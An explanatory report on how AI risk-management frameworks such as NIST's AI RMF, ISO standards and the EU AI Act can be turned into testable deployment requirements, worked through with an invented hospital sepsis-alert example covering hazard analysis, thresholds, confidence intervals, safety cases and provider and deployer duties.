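# Turning AI risk-management frameworks into deployment requirements for high-stakes systems

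## What do AI risk-management frameworks ask for, and what do they leave open?

An AI risk-management framework is guidance from a government agency or standards body on how organisations should find, measure and reduce harm from their AI systems. These frameworks apply to many kinds of AI but matter most for high-stakes systems, whose errors can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income or access to services. The best-known American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. It covers what a hospital manager, for example, should consider before switching a system on, but it doesn't specify what results would be good enough.

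### Risk and the people who handle it

Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads patients' vital signs and blood results and alerts the ward nurse when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company that built the system is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the nurse is the frontline user.

NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly, for the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is the sense that matters on a ward. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as when the system fails to flag a patient who has sepsis, or sends so many false alarms that nurses stop looking at them. A risk control is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. For example, the hospital might keep up its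 usual rounds of observations regardless of the system's output, or route an alert to a doctor if nobody answers it within fifteen minutes. A few patients will still be missed by both the system and the rounds. The risk to them is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. It will rarely be zero, so somebody has to decide how much of it the hospital can accept.

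The developer, the hospital and the nurse each have knowledge or powers that the others lack. The developer knows the training data and can change the model. The hospital knows its own patients and staffing, chooses which wards get the alerts and can turn the system off. The nurse can see the patient. NIST (2023) acknowledges that people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the other stages, so a sound early decision can be undermined later. It makes everyone involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is the right tool at all, which leaves them to work out who does what.

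That question was still open in late 2026. In NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people on AI failures and attacks, the agency listed clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among its tasks for the future. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's new name for AI.)

### The NIST framework

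NIST divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", an organisation writes its policies, trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and assigns responsibility, with executives answerable for decisions about risk. "Map" establishes the context: what the system is for, who will use it and on whom, what harm its errors would do, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under "manage", the organisation uses the results to rank the risks, chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each of them, and keeps the means to shut down a system that performs badly.

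These functions break down into 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two long. NIST warns that they are not a checklist. Once an organisation has its governance in place, it may take the functions in any order and choose which subcategories to apply.

Besides setting out its functions, the NIST framework describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias controlled. These qualities can conflict. An organisation may have to give up some accuracy to get a model that its staff can interpret. Privacy techniques can also reduce accuracy where data are sparse, and NIST notes that this can affect decisions about fairness. In a hospital, the sparse data are likely to be those on small patient groups.

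NIST wants organisations to analyse such conflicts, but it says the analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values involved in the setting, and NIST asks only that organisations reach it openly and be able to justify it. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics, and of their "precise threshold values", to human judgment.

NIST had a fair reason to leave the thresholds blank. Its *Executive Summary* describes the framework as voluntary and independent of any sector or use, so that organisations of every size can apply it. A false-alarm rate that suits a sepsis alert would mean nothing to a bank screening loan applications, and a small clinic cannot run the tests that a large hospital group can. The weakness is that an organisation faces no consequences if it adopts the framework's vocabulary but never sets its own thresholds.

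NIST has been adding to the framework and is now replacing it. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. NIST also records that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the 2023 text, the instruction would most obviously affect the category on workforce diversity. It does not mention evaluating systems for fairness and bias, which has its own subcategory, but an editor could read it broadly enough to include that.

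On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Giella (2026) traces the new name to a September executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" while keeping the existing legal definition of AI. The graphic accompanying NIST's announcement still shows the same four functions. The 2023 edition remains the finished version until 2.0 is final.

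### Standards and law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and justify the ones it omits, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against the NIST framework. The certificate covers the management system and not the product, so a hospital could hold a valid one and still have a sepsis alert that misses half of sepsis cases, provided that it had followed its own procedures for assessing the alert. A companion document from earlier in 2023, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management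 to AI, but contains no requirements that an auditor could certify.

Product-safety standards are closer to clinical use. ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, sets out how manufacturers should manage the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer states the intended use, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, applies controls, judges the residual risk, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use. The standard also ranks the controls. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms. Warnings and training come last because they work only if a busy person remembers them. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, and leaves the manufacturer to set and defend its own criteria. It is written for developers and does not cover a clinician's decision to use a device in a particular procedure, or AI products outside the legal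 definition of a medical device.

Unlike all of these, binding law lets a regulator or court compel compliance. The EU AI Act, for example, places separate duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and backs them with fines. But legislators tend to require "acceptable" residual risk or "appropriate" accuracy without setting numbers, and rely on standards bodies for the technical detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can often presume that it has met the law. This leaves the open questions to the standards committees, which, as with ISO 14971, leave them to the organisation that has to comply.

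### What "valid and reliable" leaves to a hospital

One of the subcategories under "measure" begins: "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." NIST takes its definitions of both words from ISO. Validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A reliable system can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Neither definition can be applied until somebody has written down the requirements, the interval and the conditions. NIST's own example of a system requirement is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", which no tester could mark as passed or failed. The framework leaves these details open, so the hospital would have to set testable requirements, a time interval and operating conditions for its sepsis alert.

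A hospital using a sepsis alert system would first have to decide what to count. NIST suggests false positive and false negative rates, along with some measure of how people and the system perform together. But counting missed cases requires a definition of sepsis, and clinicians have used more than one. The hospital also needs a rule for how early an alert must arrive to count as a success. A correct alert is useless if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, and counting it would overstate how well the system works.

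Then there is the matter of which patients to test on. NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and in a hospital those conditions vary from one floor to the next. Take an invented system that catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of the patients who do not have it. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it catches 80 of them and raises 90 false alarms, so nearly half of its alerts are right. On a surgical ward where only 10 in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same system catches 8 and raises 99 false alarms. About one alert in thirteen is right, and the nurses there will soon learn to expect nothing from it. A developer could truthfully report the same two percentages to both wards. (In practice the percentages would probably shift between the wards too, which is a further reason for the hospital to run its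 own test.)

Testing cannot settle the threshold, because choosing it requires a value judgment. Suppose the hospital can make the system in the emergency department more sensitive, so that it catches 90 of the 100 cases instead of 80, while false alarms rise from 90 to 270. Ten more patients would get an early warning, but there would be 180 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra patient. The more sensitive setting is better only if one missed case is worse than 18 wasted trips to a bedside. That judgment should take into account how many nurses work the night shift and what those trips take away from other patients. NIST tells the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance but gives no figure.

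NIST's text calls for testing by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a developer could satisfy the subcategory using only its own staff. The hospital could insist on testing the system itself, if it has the analysts, or pay someone else to do it. It would also have to name the person who reads the result and has the authority to refuse deployment.

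NIST asks for an explicit decision on whether deployment should proceed. It later asks for working mechanisms, with responsibilities assigned, to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes go wrong. The hospital still has to specify how many missed cases over how many weeks would trigger a shutdown, who may order one overnight, and how the ward will watch for sepsis once the alerts stop. Without those details, a monitoring team can record a decline for months and nobody is required to act on it.

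Ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) gave an early account of this gap. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, which were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading. To the extent that principles work in medicine, they work because doctors share an aim and owe a duty to the patient, inherit a long professional history with its own norms, have tested methods for putting principles into practice, and answer to courts and licensing bodies. AI developers had none of this to a comparable degree, so agreement on words such as "fairness" could hide deep disagreement about what anyone should do.

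He compared medicine with AI development, and a hospital that deploys AI is involved in both. Its doctors and nurses already owe duties to patients and answer for their mistakes. But when the hospital consults the NIST framework before launching a sepsis alert, it still lacks the third item on his list, a proven method for turning principles into testable requirements.

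## How does a principle become a requirement that can be tested?

Safety engineers have been turning broad aims into specific requirements since the 1950s, and several research groups have now applied their methods to AI. Engineers first write down what a system is for and where it will run. They list the ways it could lead to harm, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, decide how much risk to accept, and choose controls. They write deployment requirements only after these steps. A deployment requirement is a checkable condition on a system in use, with a measure, a threshold, an owner, evidence, and a consequence if the system doesn't meet it. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

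A hypothetical hospital that admits 1,000 adults a month, of whom 50 (5%) develop sepsis, is considering buying a sepsis alert. The developer reports a sensitivity of 80%, which is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags, and a specificity of 90%, which is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. In an average month, the alert would flag 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and raise 95 false alarms among the other 950. About 30% of its 135 alerts would be correct. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert, the hospital would need 22.5 hours of nursing time a month to handle them.

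### Intended use and setting

The developer's statement of intended use says what a system is for, who uses it, on whom and in what setting. For the invented alert, it might read "to prompt a nurse to check an adult inpatient for sepsis". The hospital has to narrow that down to its own wards, say the general wards but not intensive care or maternity. The nurse who gets an alert examines the patient and calls a doctor if she suspects sepsis. The hospital also writes down that the absence of an alert is never a reason to skip a check.

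Richard Hawkins, a safety engineer at the University of York, gives a good example of this kind of precision in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). He starts with the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and defines each term. The "insulin pump" is the one described in a particular design document, "routine use" means following the user's guide and the treatment guidelines, and "adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced the risk from every hazard to as low as reasonably practicable.

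The setting can matter as much as the product. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that a model predicting deaths among Covid patients in intensive care is highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which change with the number of free beds. For a cancer-screening system, they want the developer to specify which X-ray machines it works with and how closely an independent clinician checks its output.

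### Finding the hazards

Many hospitals already use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from the aerospace and car industries. A team draws a process as a flowchart and asks what could fail at each step. It scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, for probability and for how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the highest numbers first. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* works through an example for a clinical AI system. A hardware failure has a risk priority number of 5, because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it. A model that isn't robust has a risk priority number of 240, largely because its errors are hard to spot.

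Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked how well the method works. Two teams, from two teaching hospitals in the same NHS trust, had used it to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents, and seven of the other nine were omitted doses. The sample is small, but it is surprising that two teams of hospital staff did not anticipate omitted doses.

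Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores. The scores are rankings, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product of three rankings has no clear meaning. A failure with a severity of 3 and a probability of 8 gets the same product as one with a severity of 8 and a probability of 3, if both are equally hard to detect, even though the first might be a frequent nuisance and the second might occasionally kill someone.

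The scorers often disagree as well. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports on a UK centre planning lung radiotherapy. Before the team met to agree on final figures, individual scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failures. The method also takes time that wards may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight. Seven of the others were not completed because the participants had no time. A hospital can still use FMEA to list failures, but it shouldn't put much trust in the ranking.

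System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that many accidents happen without any component failing, as Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook*. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. Although every component worked as required, the software took the signals for a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

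An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow if the command never comes, is the wrong one, comes at the wrong time, stops too soon, or goes on too long. Finally, the team works out how each of the harmful cases could happen.

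In the invented hospital, the alert prompts the nurse to call the doctor, who orders antibiotics. The nurse's call alone can go wrong in several ways, even if the software has no fault. She might not call because her last six alerts were all false. She might call about a patient who doesn't have sepsis and who then gets unnecessary antibiotics. She might call an hour late because the alert arrived during a shift handover. Or she might dismiss the alert, intending to call in a minute, and so silence her only reminder. Asking what happens if a command is never given also covers the kind of omission that the two antibiotic teams overlooked.

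STPA restates each hazard as a constraint that forbids it, but the constraint may still be too vague to test. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to doctors working with diagnostic AI and identifies 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. One hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is only that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on it.

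Hagiwara and colleagues suggest a measurable trigger for review: the interface should prompt the doctor to look again when two methods of explaining an AI diagnosis disagree. On 40 images of skin lesions, they compared two methods that highlight the parts of the picture behind a diagnosis. The highlighted areas had an average overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a warning triggered by low agreement would appear for many patients. The researchers have not yet tested the interface with clinicians, so nobody knows whether the warning would make doctors more careful or just annoy them.

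Experts also disagree about how much time and money STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas, who are promoting their own method, report that it found everything older methods found, and more, with much less time and money. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. In a Google pilot cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Few hospitals can spare such engineers, but most could spend an afternoon analysing the nurse's call to the doctor.

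### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Late treatment for sepsis can kill, so the severity is high. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on what else the ward does to catch sepsis. Suppose that before the hospital buys the alert, the nurses' observation rounds catch 35 of the 50 monthly cases in time and miss 15, and that the alert misses 10 of the 50. If the rounds and the alert miss patients independently of each other, both will miss only three patients a month. If every patient the alert misses is one the nurses would miss too, the figure is ten. The actual number is probably in between, since a patient with unusual symptoms is hard for both to detect. The residual risk is therefore between three and ten late treatments a month, provided that nurses act on the alerts and do their rounds as carefully as before.

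The AMLAS guidance lists three sources for judging whether that is acceptable: the performance of whatever the new system replaces, existing safety standards, and the views of stakeholders who know the setting. The alert is clearly better than current practice, under which 15 treatments a month are late. But the hospital might do better by spending the same money on more nurses, and a comparison with current practice won't show that. Hawkins and colleagues mention experts and users as stakeholders but not patients, who bear the risk.

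The EU AI Act gives no figure either. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* web page requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It is important that one named person can say no, so in the invented hospital the medical director makes and signs the decision after hearing from the chief nurse, the ward staff and a patients' group.

### Choosing controls

Article 9 ranks risk controls in much the same order as ISO 14971: design changes first, then safeguards, then information and training.

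In the invented hospital, one hazard is that the alert stays silent about a patient with sepsis because a blood result is late. A design change would make the software show "not enough data" instead of nothing. As a safeguard, the hospital could add any patient without a recent result to a list for the next observation round. Training would mean reminding nurses that silence doesn't mean a patient is well, but this would stop working once the ward got busy. A hospital that buys its software usually can't change the design itself, so it has to request the change before signing the contract.

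In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested a design change to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The model had learned from past patients' records, with a reward when a patient survived for 90 days. The researchers used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions in terms a computer could check. One was giving no vasopressors and no more than 20 millilitres of fluid an hour to a patient with very low blood pressure.

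Human clinicians had made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The original model recommended one at 20,079 points. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for these decisions, the number fell to 18,929. They report this as 12% below the human figure, but it is only about 6% below the original model's. A hospital would still want a safeguard, such as a separate check that blocks a dangerous dose before a doctor sees it. The comparison with humans also needs care, because some of the doctors may have had good reasons that the records don't show. Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

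### From a hazard to a number

AMLAS was designed to link the hazards of a whole system to requirements for the machine-learning model inside it. In one example, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The model draws boxes around objects in a camera image but does not identify crossings, so engineers must restate the requirement in terms of the boxes. Each box must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. For cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues expect the requirements to specify true-positive and false-positive rates, based on how well human experts perform and how closely someone checks the model's output.

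*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the law. It groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings, such as human oversight, robustness and record-keeping. It then splits these into 48 narrower requirements and matches them to 66 checks, drawing on international standards, audit manuals and research. Each check is either a test of how the system behaves or a "control", meaning a check on processes, documents or built-in safeguards. Each check targets the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

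The list gives an organisation a place to start, and an auditor can trace every check back to a legal duty. But only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. All seven checks under human oversight are controls. One confirms that a person can take over from the system at any time, but none measures how often people do so when they should.

The 66 checks also have no pass marks. Buscemi and colleagues tried their list on software that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Their published table includes the detection rate among the evidence to provide, but sets no minimum. The omission is deliberate, because they intend the list as a common structure for others to fill in. But Article 9 requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so somebody still has to define these before testing.

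The invented hospital settles on two requirements. The alert must flag at least 75% of patients with sepsis, and it must take up no more than 30 hours of nursing time a month. If each alert takes ten minutes, that allows at most 180 alerts a month.

### How many patients does a threshold need?

Before the alert goes live, the hospital runs it silently. The software processes real patients' data, but nobody on the wards sees the results. Suppose that after a month it has flagged 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis. That is 80%, which is above the 75% threshold, but with so few patients, chance can strongly affect the result.

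A confidence interval shows how large. The version that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well for proportions. If *p* is the observed proportion and *n* the number of cases, the ends of the 95% interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

When the alert has flagged 40 of 50 patients, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. An alert that catches only 70% of cases could plausibly have produced this result, so the hospital can't yet conclude that its requirement has been met. After six months at the same rate, the alert has flagged 240 of 300 patients, and the interval runs from about 75% to 84%. The whole interval is now above the 75% threshold, though one fewer flagged patient would have put its lower end below.

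To complete the requirement "sensitivity at least 75%", the hospital also has to state how many cases the test must include and whether the threshold applies to the observed sensitivity or to the lower end of its confidence interval. If it chooses the lower end and 300 cases, an alert with a true sensitivity of 75% has about one chance in 40 of passing. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% passes only a little more than half the time, while one at 85% almost always passes. A hospital that wants to give the 80% alert a better chance has to run a longer trial to collect more cases.

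False alarms are much quicker to measure, because each month supplies 950 patients without sepsis. If the alert stays silent for 855 of them, the interval for its specificity is only 88% to 92%. Suppose specificity on these wards is 80%, not the 90% the developer reported. (Outside researchers found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American health-records company, performed much worse than advertised.) Alerts then rise from 135 to 230 a month, and only 17% of them are right. They take up more than 38 hours of nursing time, well over the limit, and the hospital knows this after four weeks.

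Small groups of patients may provide too few cases to test a requirement. If one in ten sepsis cases occurs in people with kidney failure, six months of testing will yield about 30 such cases. Even if the alert flags 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 63% to 90%, so the hospital can't claim to have shown that the alert works for these patients. It could pool its data with other hospitals, keep collecting cases after launch, or leave the group out of the intended use for now.

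### The finished requirement

The invented hospital's requirement might look like this.

| Part | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Adult inpatients on the general wards. |
| Measures | Sensitivity: the share of patients with sepsis, by the hospital's written definition, whom the alert flags before a doctor orders antibiotics. Workload: the number of alerts a month. |
| Thresholds | In a silent trial with at least 300 sepsis cases, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity is 75% or more (240 of 300). The alert fires no more than 180 times in any month. |
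| Owner | The medical director decides. A named sepsis nurse compiles the figures every month. |
| Evidence | Two clinicians who cannot see the alerts review patients' records and decide who had sepsis, and when. The hospital keeps their decisions and the alert log. |
| Consequence | If the alert misses either threshold, the hospital does not switch it on. |
| Switching off | The duty manager, at any hour, switches the alert off if its data feed fails for more than an hour. The medical director switches it off within a day of a monthly report in which the whole 95% interval for that month's sensitivity is below 75% (31 or fewer of 50 cases), the alert has flagged fewer than 225 of the latest 300 cases, or it has fired more than 180 times for the second month running. |
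| While it is off | The duty manager tells every ward at once, and nurses add a sepsis score to each observation round. |
| Switching back on | The medical director signs once staff have found the cause and the alert has passed a new test, on stored records if possible. |

There are two rules about missed cases because a single rule would either trip too often by chance or react too slowly. If the hospital switched the alert off after any month in which it flagged fewer than 75% of cases, an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would trip that rule nearly one month in five by chance alone, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the rule. The same alert will flag 31 or fewer of 50 cases only about one month in 400, so a result that bad almost certainly means something is wrong. A slow decline might never produce such a month, so the other rule covers the latest 300 cases. Once an alert's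 true sensitivity has been 70% for six months, that rule will catch the decline about 97% of the time.

Counting missed cases takes the most work. The alert log records which patients the software flagged, but someone has to check the other 865 each month for sepsis. Counting gets harder after launch because an alert can prompt the tests that lead to a diagnosis. Sepsis cases that the software flags are then more likely to be counted than those it misses, which makes its sensitivity look higher than it is. This is another reason to run the main test silently, with alerts hidden from clinicians.

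### Value judgments and harms that nobody can count

Setting the numbers in the table involves moral choices, even though they look technical. About 600 patients a year develop sepsis in the invented hospital, so a threshold of 75% allows the alert to miss up to 150 of them. The workload limit restricts how much nursing time the hospital will spend to catch the others. The alert takes 34 minutes of nursing time per patient correctly flagged at the developer's specificity, and almost an hour at 80% specificity.

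A hospital that sets no threshold still uses the software's default setting. Whoever picked that default has already decided how to balance missed cases against false alarms, usually without telling anyone why. Critics could fairly object that a numerical requirement makes this moral choice look like a finding, but a written threshold with a named owner at least gives the nurses and the patients' group something to dispute.

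When experts can't agree on a cut-off, testers can also check whether the choice changes the result. Festor and colleagues found no agreed definition of low or high blood pressure, so they compared the AI Clinician with human doctors over a range of values. In three of the four scenarios, the model made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors throughout the range. In the fourth, the difference was not statistically significant. Readers who would have chosen a different cut-off can therefore still use most of the results.

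Harms to dignity and trust are harder to turn into testable requirements. The invented alert's 95 false alarms a month mean that nurses examine 95 patients unnecessarily. Some of the patients are asleep, and some will be frightened for the rest of the night. Buscemi and colleagues' list offers little help here. Its ethics checks include whether the system's design aligns with fundamental rights and whether the organisation has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer, but a hospital could pass both without anyone speaking to a patient.

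A hospital could count complaints to measure dignity, but complaints also fall when patients give up on complaining. It would be better to drop the number and require nurses to tell each patient why they are checking. The hospital can also require a named manager to interview 20 patients every three months, report what they said, and change the procedure if necessary. An inspector can verify all of this without a measure of dignity. When budgets are tight, however, requirements with numbers tend to take priority over those without.

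### The safety case

Engineers developed safety cases in response to disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Britain's nuclear, rail and defence industries rely on them, and the NHS requires them for health software. The writer of a safety case breaks a main claim down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the invented alert, the main claim is that it is acceptably safe for prompting sepsis checks on the general wards. The smaller claims cover each hazard, such as missed cases, false alarms and late data. The silent trial provides evidence for the claim about missed cases.

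Hawkins recommends keeping three kinds of argument separate. The risk argument covers how the controls deal with each hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, for example that the clinicians who reviewed the records could not see the alerts. The operational argument covers what staff must keep doing once the system is live. He warns that mixing them produces a long, rambling argument in which readers lose sight of the risks.

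AMLAS provides argument templates for the machine-learning part of a safety case. A developer works through six stages, completing part of the argument at the end of each: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete AMLAS safety case for software that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian, counts 34 pieces of evidence in total. Producing that evidence is a job for the developer rather than a hospital ward.

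AMLAS leaves the hospital with work to do because it takes the safety requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk, as given, on the explicit assumption that they are correct. A developer could therefore write a flawless AMLAS case for an alert that meets the wrong target. In the comparison by Hagiwara and colleagues, AMLAS also gives the least attention to how clinicians interpret and act on the output, and STPA gives the most, so the two methods complement each other. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for an ambulance service, addresses some of the same issues. It starts with a hazard analysis of the clinical system, derives requirements for the AI and its user interface, and then tests them in simulation. The measures include how quickly people recognise the emergency and act, and how heavy they find the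 workload.

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people write them to persuade. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had declared it safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with documents that were too long, obscure, outsourced to contractors, and written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, argues that the format itself encourages this, because someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

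People have drawn opposite lessons from the Nimrod accident. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave also found, in a passage Hawkins quotes, that preparing the safety case with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. On that reading, the fault lay in how people prepared the safety case. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* similarly criticizes Leveson for dwelling on one famous failure and giving too little space to those who have found benefits in safety cases.

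Defenders have proposed several remedies, most of which require someone to argue against the case. Hawkins has the writers look for challenges to each step of the argument, deal with them before going on, and later submit the whole case to independent review. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a systematic search for "defeaters", meaning information that casts doubt on part of the argument. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a standard form for recording defeaters, which they tried in two case studies. A defeater for the invented alert might be that the silent trial ran from April to September and so missed the winter, when wards are fullest.

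Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers who write a safety case only when a model is ready for release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. A safety case that is started early can still change the design, and it should stay in use until the system is retired. For a hospital, this means starting the safety case before signing the contract.

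Some researchers would rather calculate how confident a reader should be in the argument. According to a NASA report, there was little known evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice.

Whether safety cases improve safety is an open question, as some of their strongest advocates admit. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of York, where much of the method was developed, calls the evidence for the method's value poor. That evidence consists mostly of interviews and accounts of individual projects. Major accidents are rare, so it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. The paper adds that most other safety activities are equally unproven, and that safety cases should be compared with whatever else an organisation could do with the same money and effort. A hospital with only a few weeks of an analyst's time should spend them on the silent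 trial, because a safety case without one would have nothing to support its main claim.

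## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between providers and deployers?

The hospital in the invented example chose its own thresholds and decided who could refuse the sepsis alert. In the European Union, the AI Act will soon settle some of these matters by law. It places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the developer, which it calls the "provider", and fewer on the deployer.

A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that builds an alert for its own wards therefore takes on both sets of duties. The Act has no separate role for employees such as nurses, and places the duties on their employer.

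The Act came into force in August 2024, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU Council approved an amending law in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). That law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and duties for the products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

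### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers AI that is a product under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. It applies only if that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The other route covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for a public benefit.

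The sepsis alert would almost certainly count as high-risk under the product route. EU medical-device law treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a device, and usually requires a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a national authority) to assess it. Manufacturers can certify some low-risk devices themselves, and AI in those devices does not count as high-risk under this route.

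Under Annex III, classification depends on the purpose the provider states. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats sales materials, instructions and technical documents as evidence of that purpose, so a provider can't rule out a use in its terms of service while advertising the product for it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk either, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that classification.

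Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment someone else will make. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their health or behaviour from personal data, never qualifies for the exemption. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons and register the system, but no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale.

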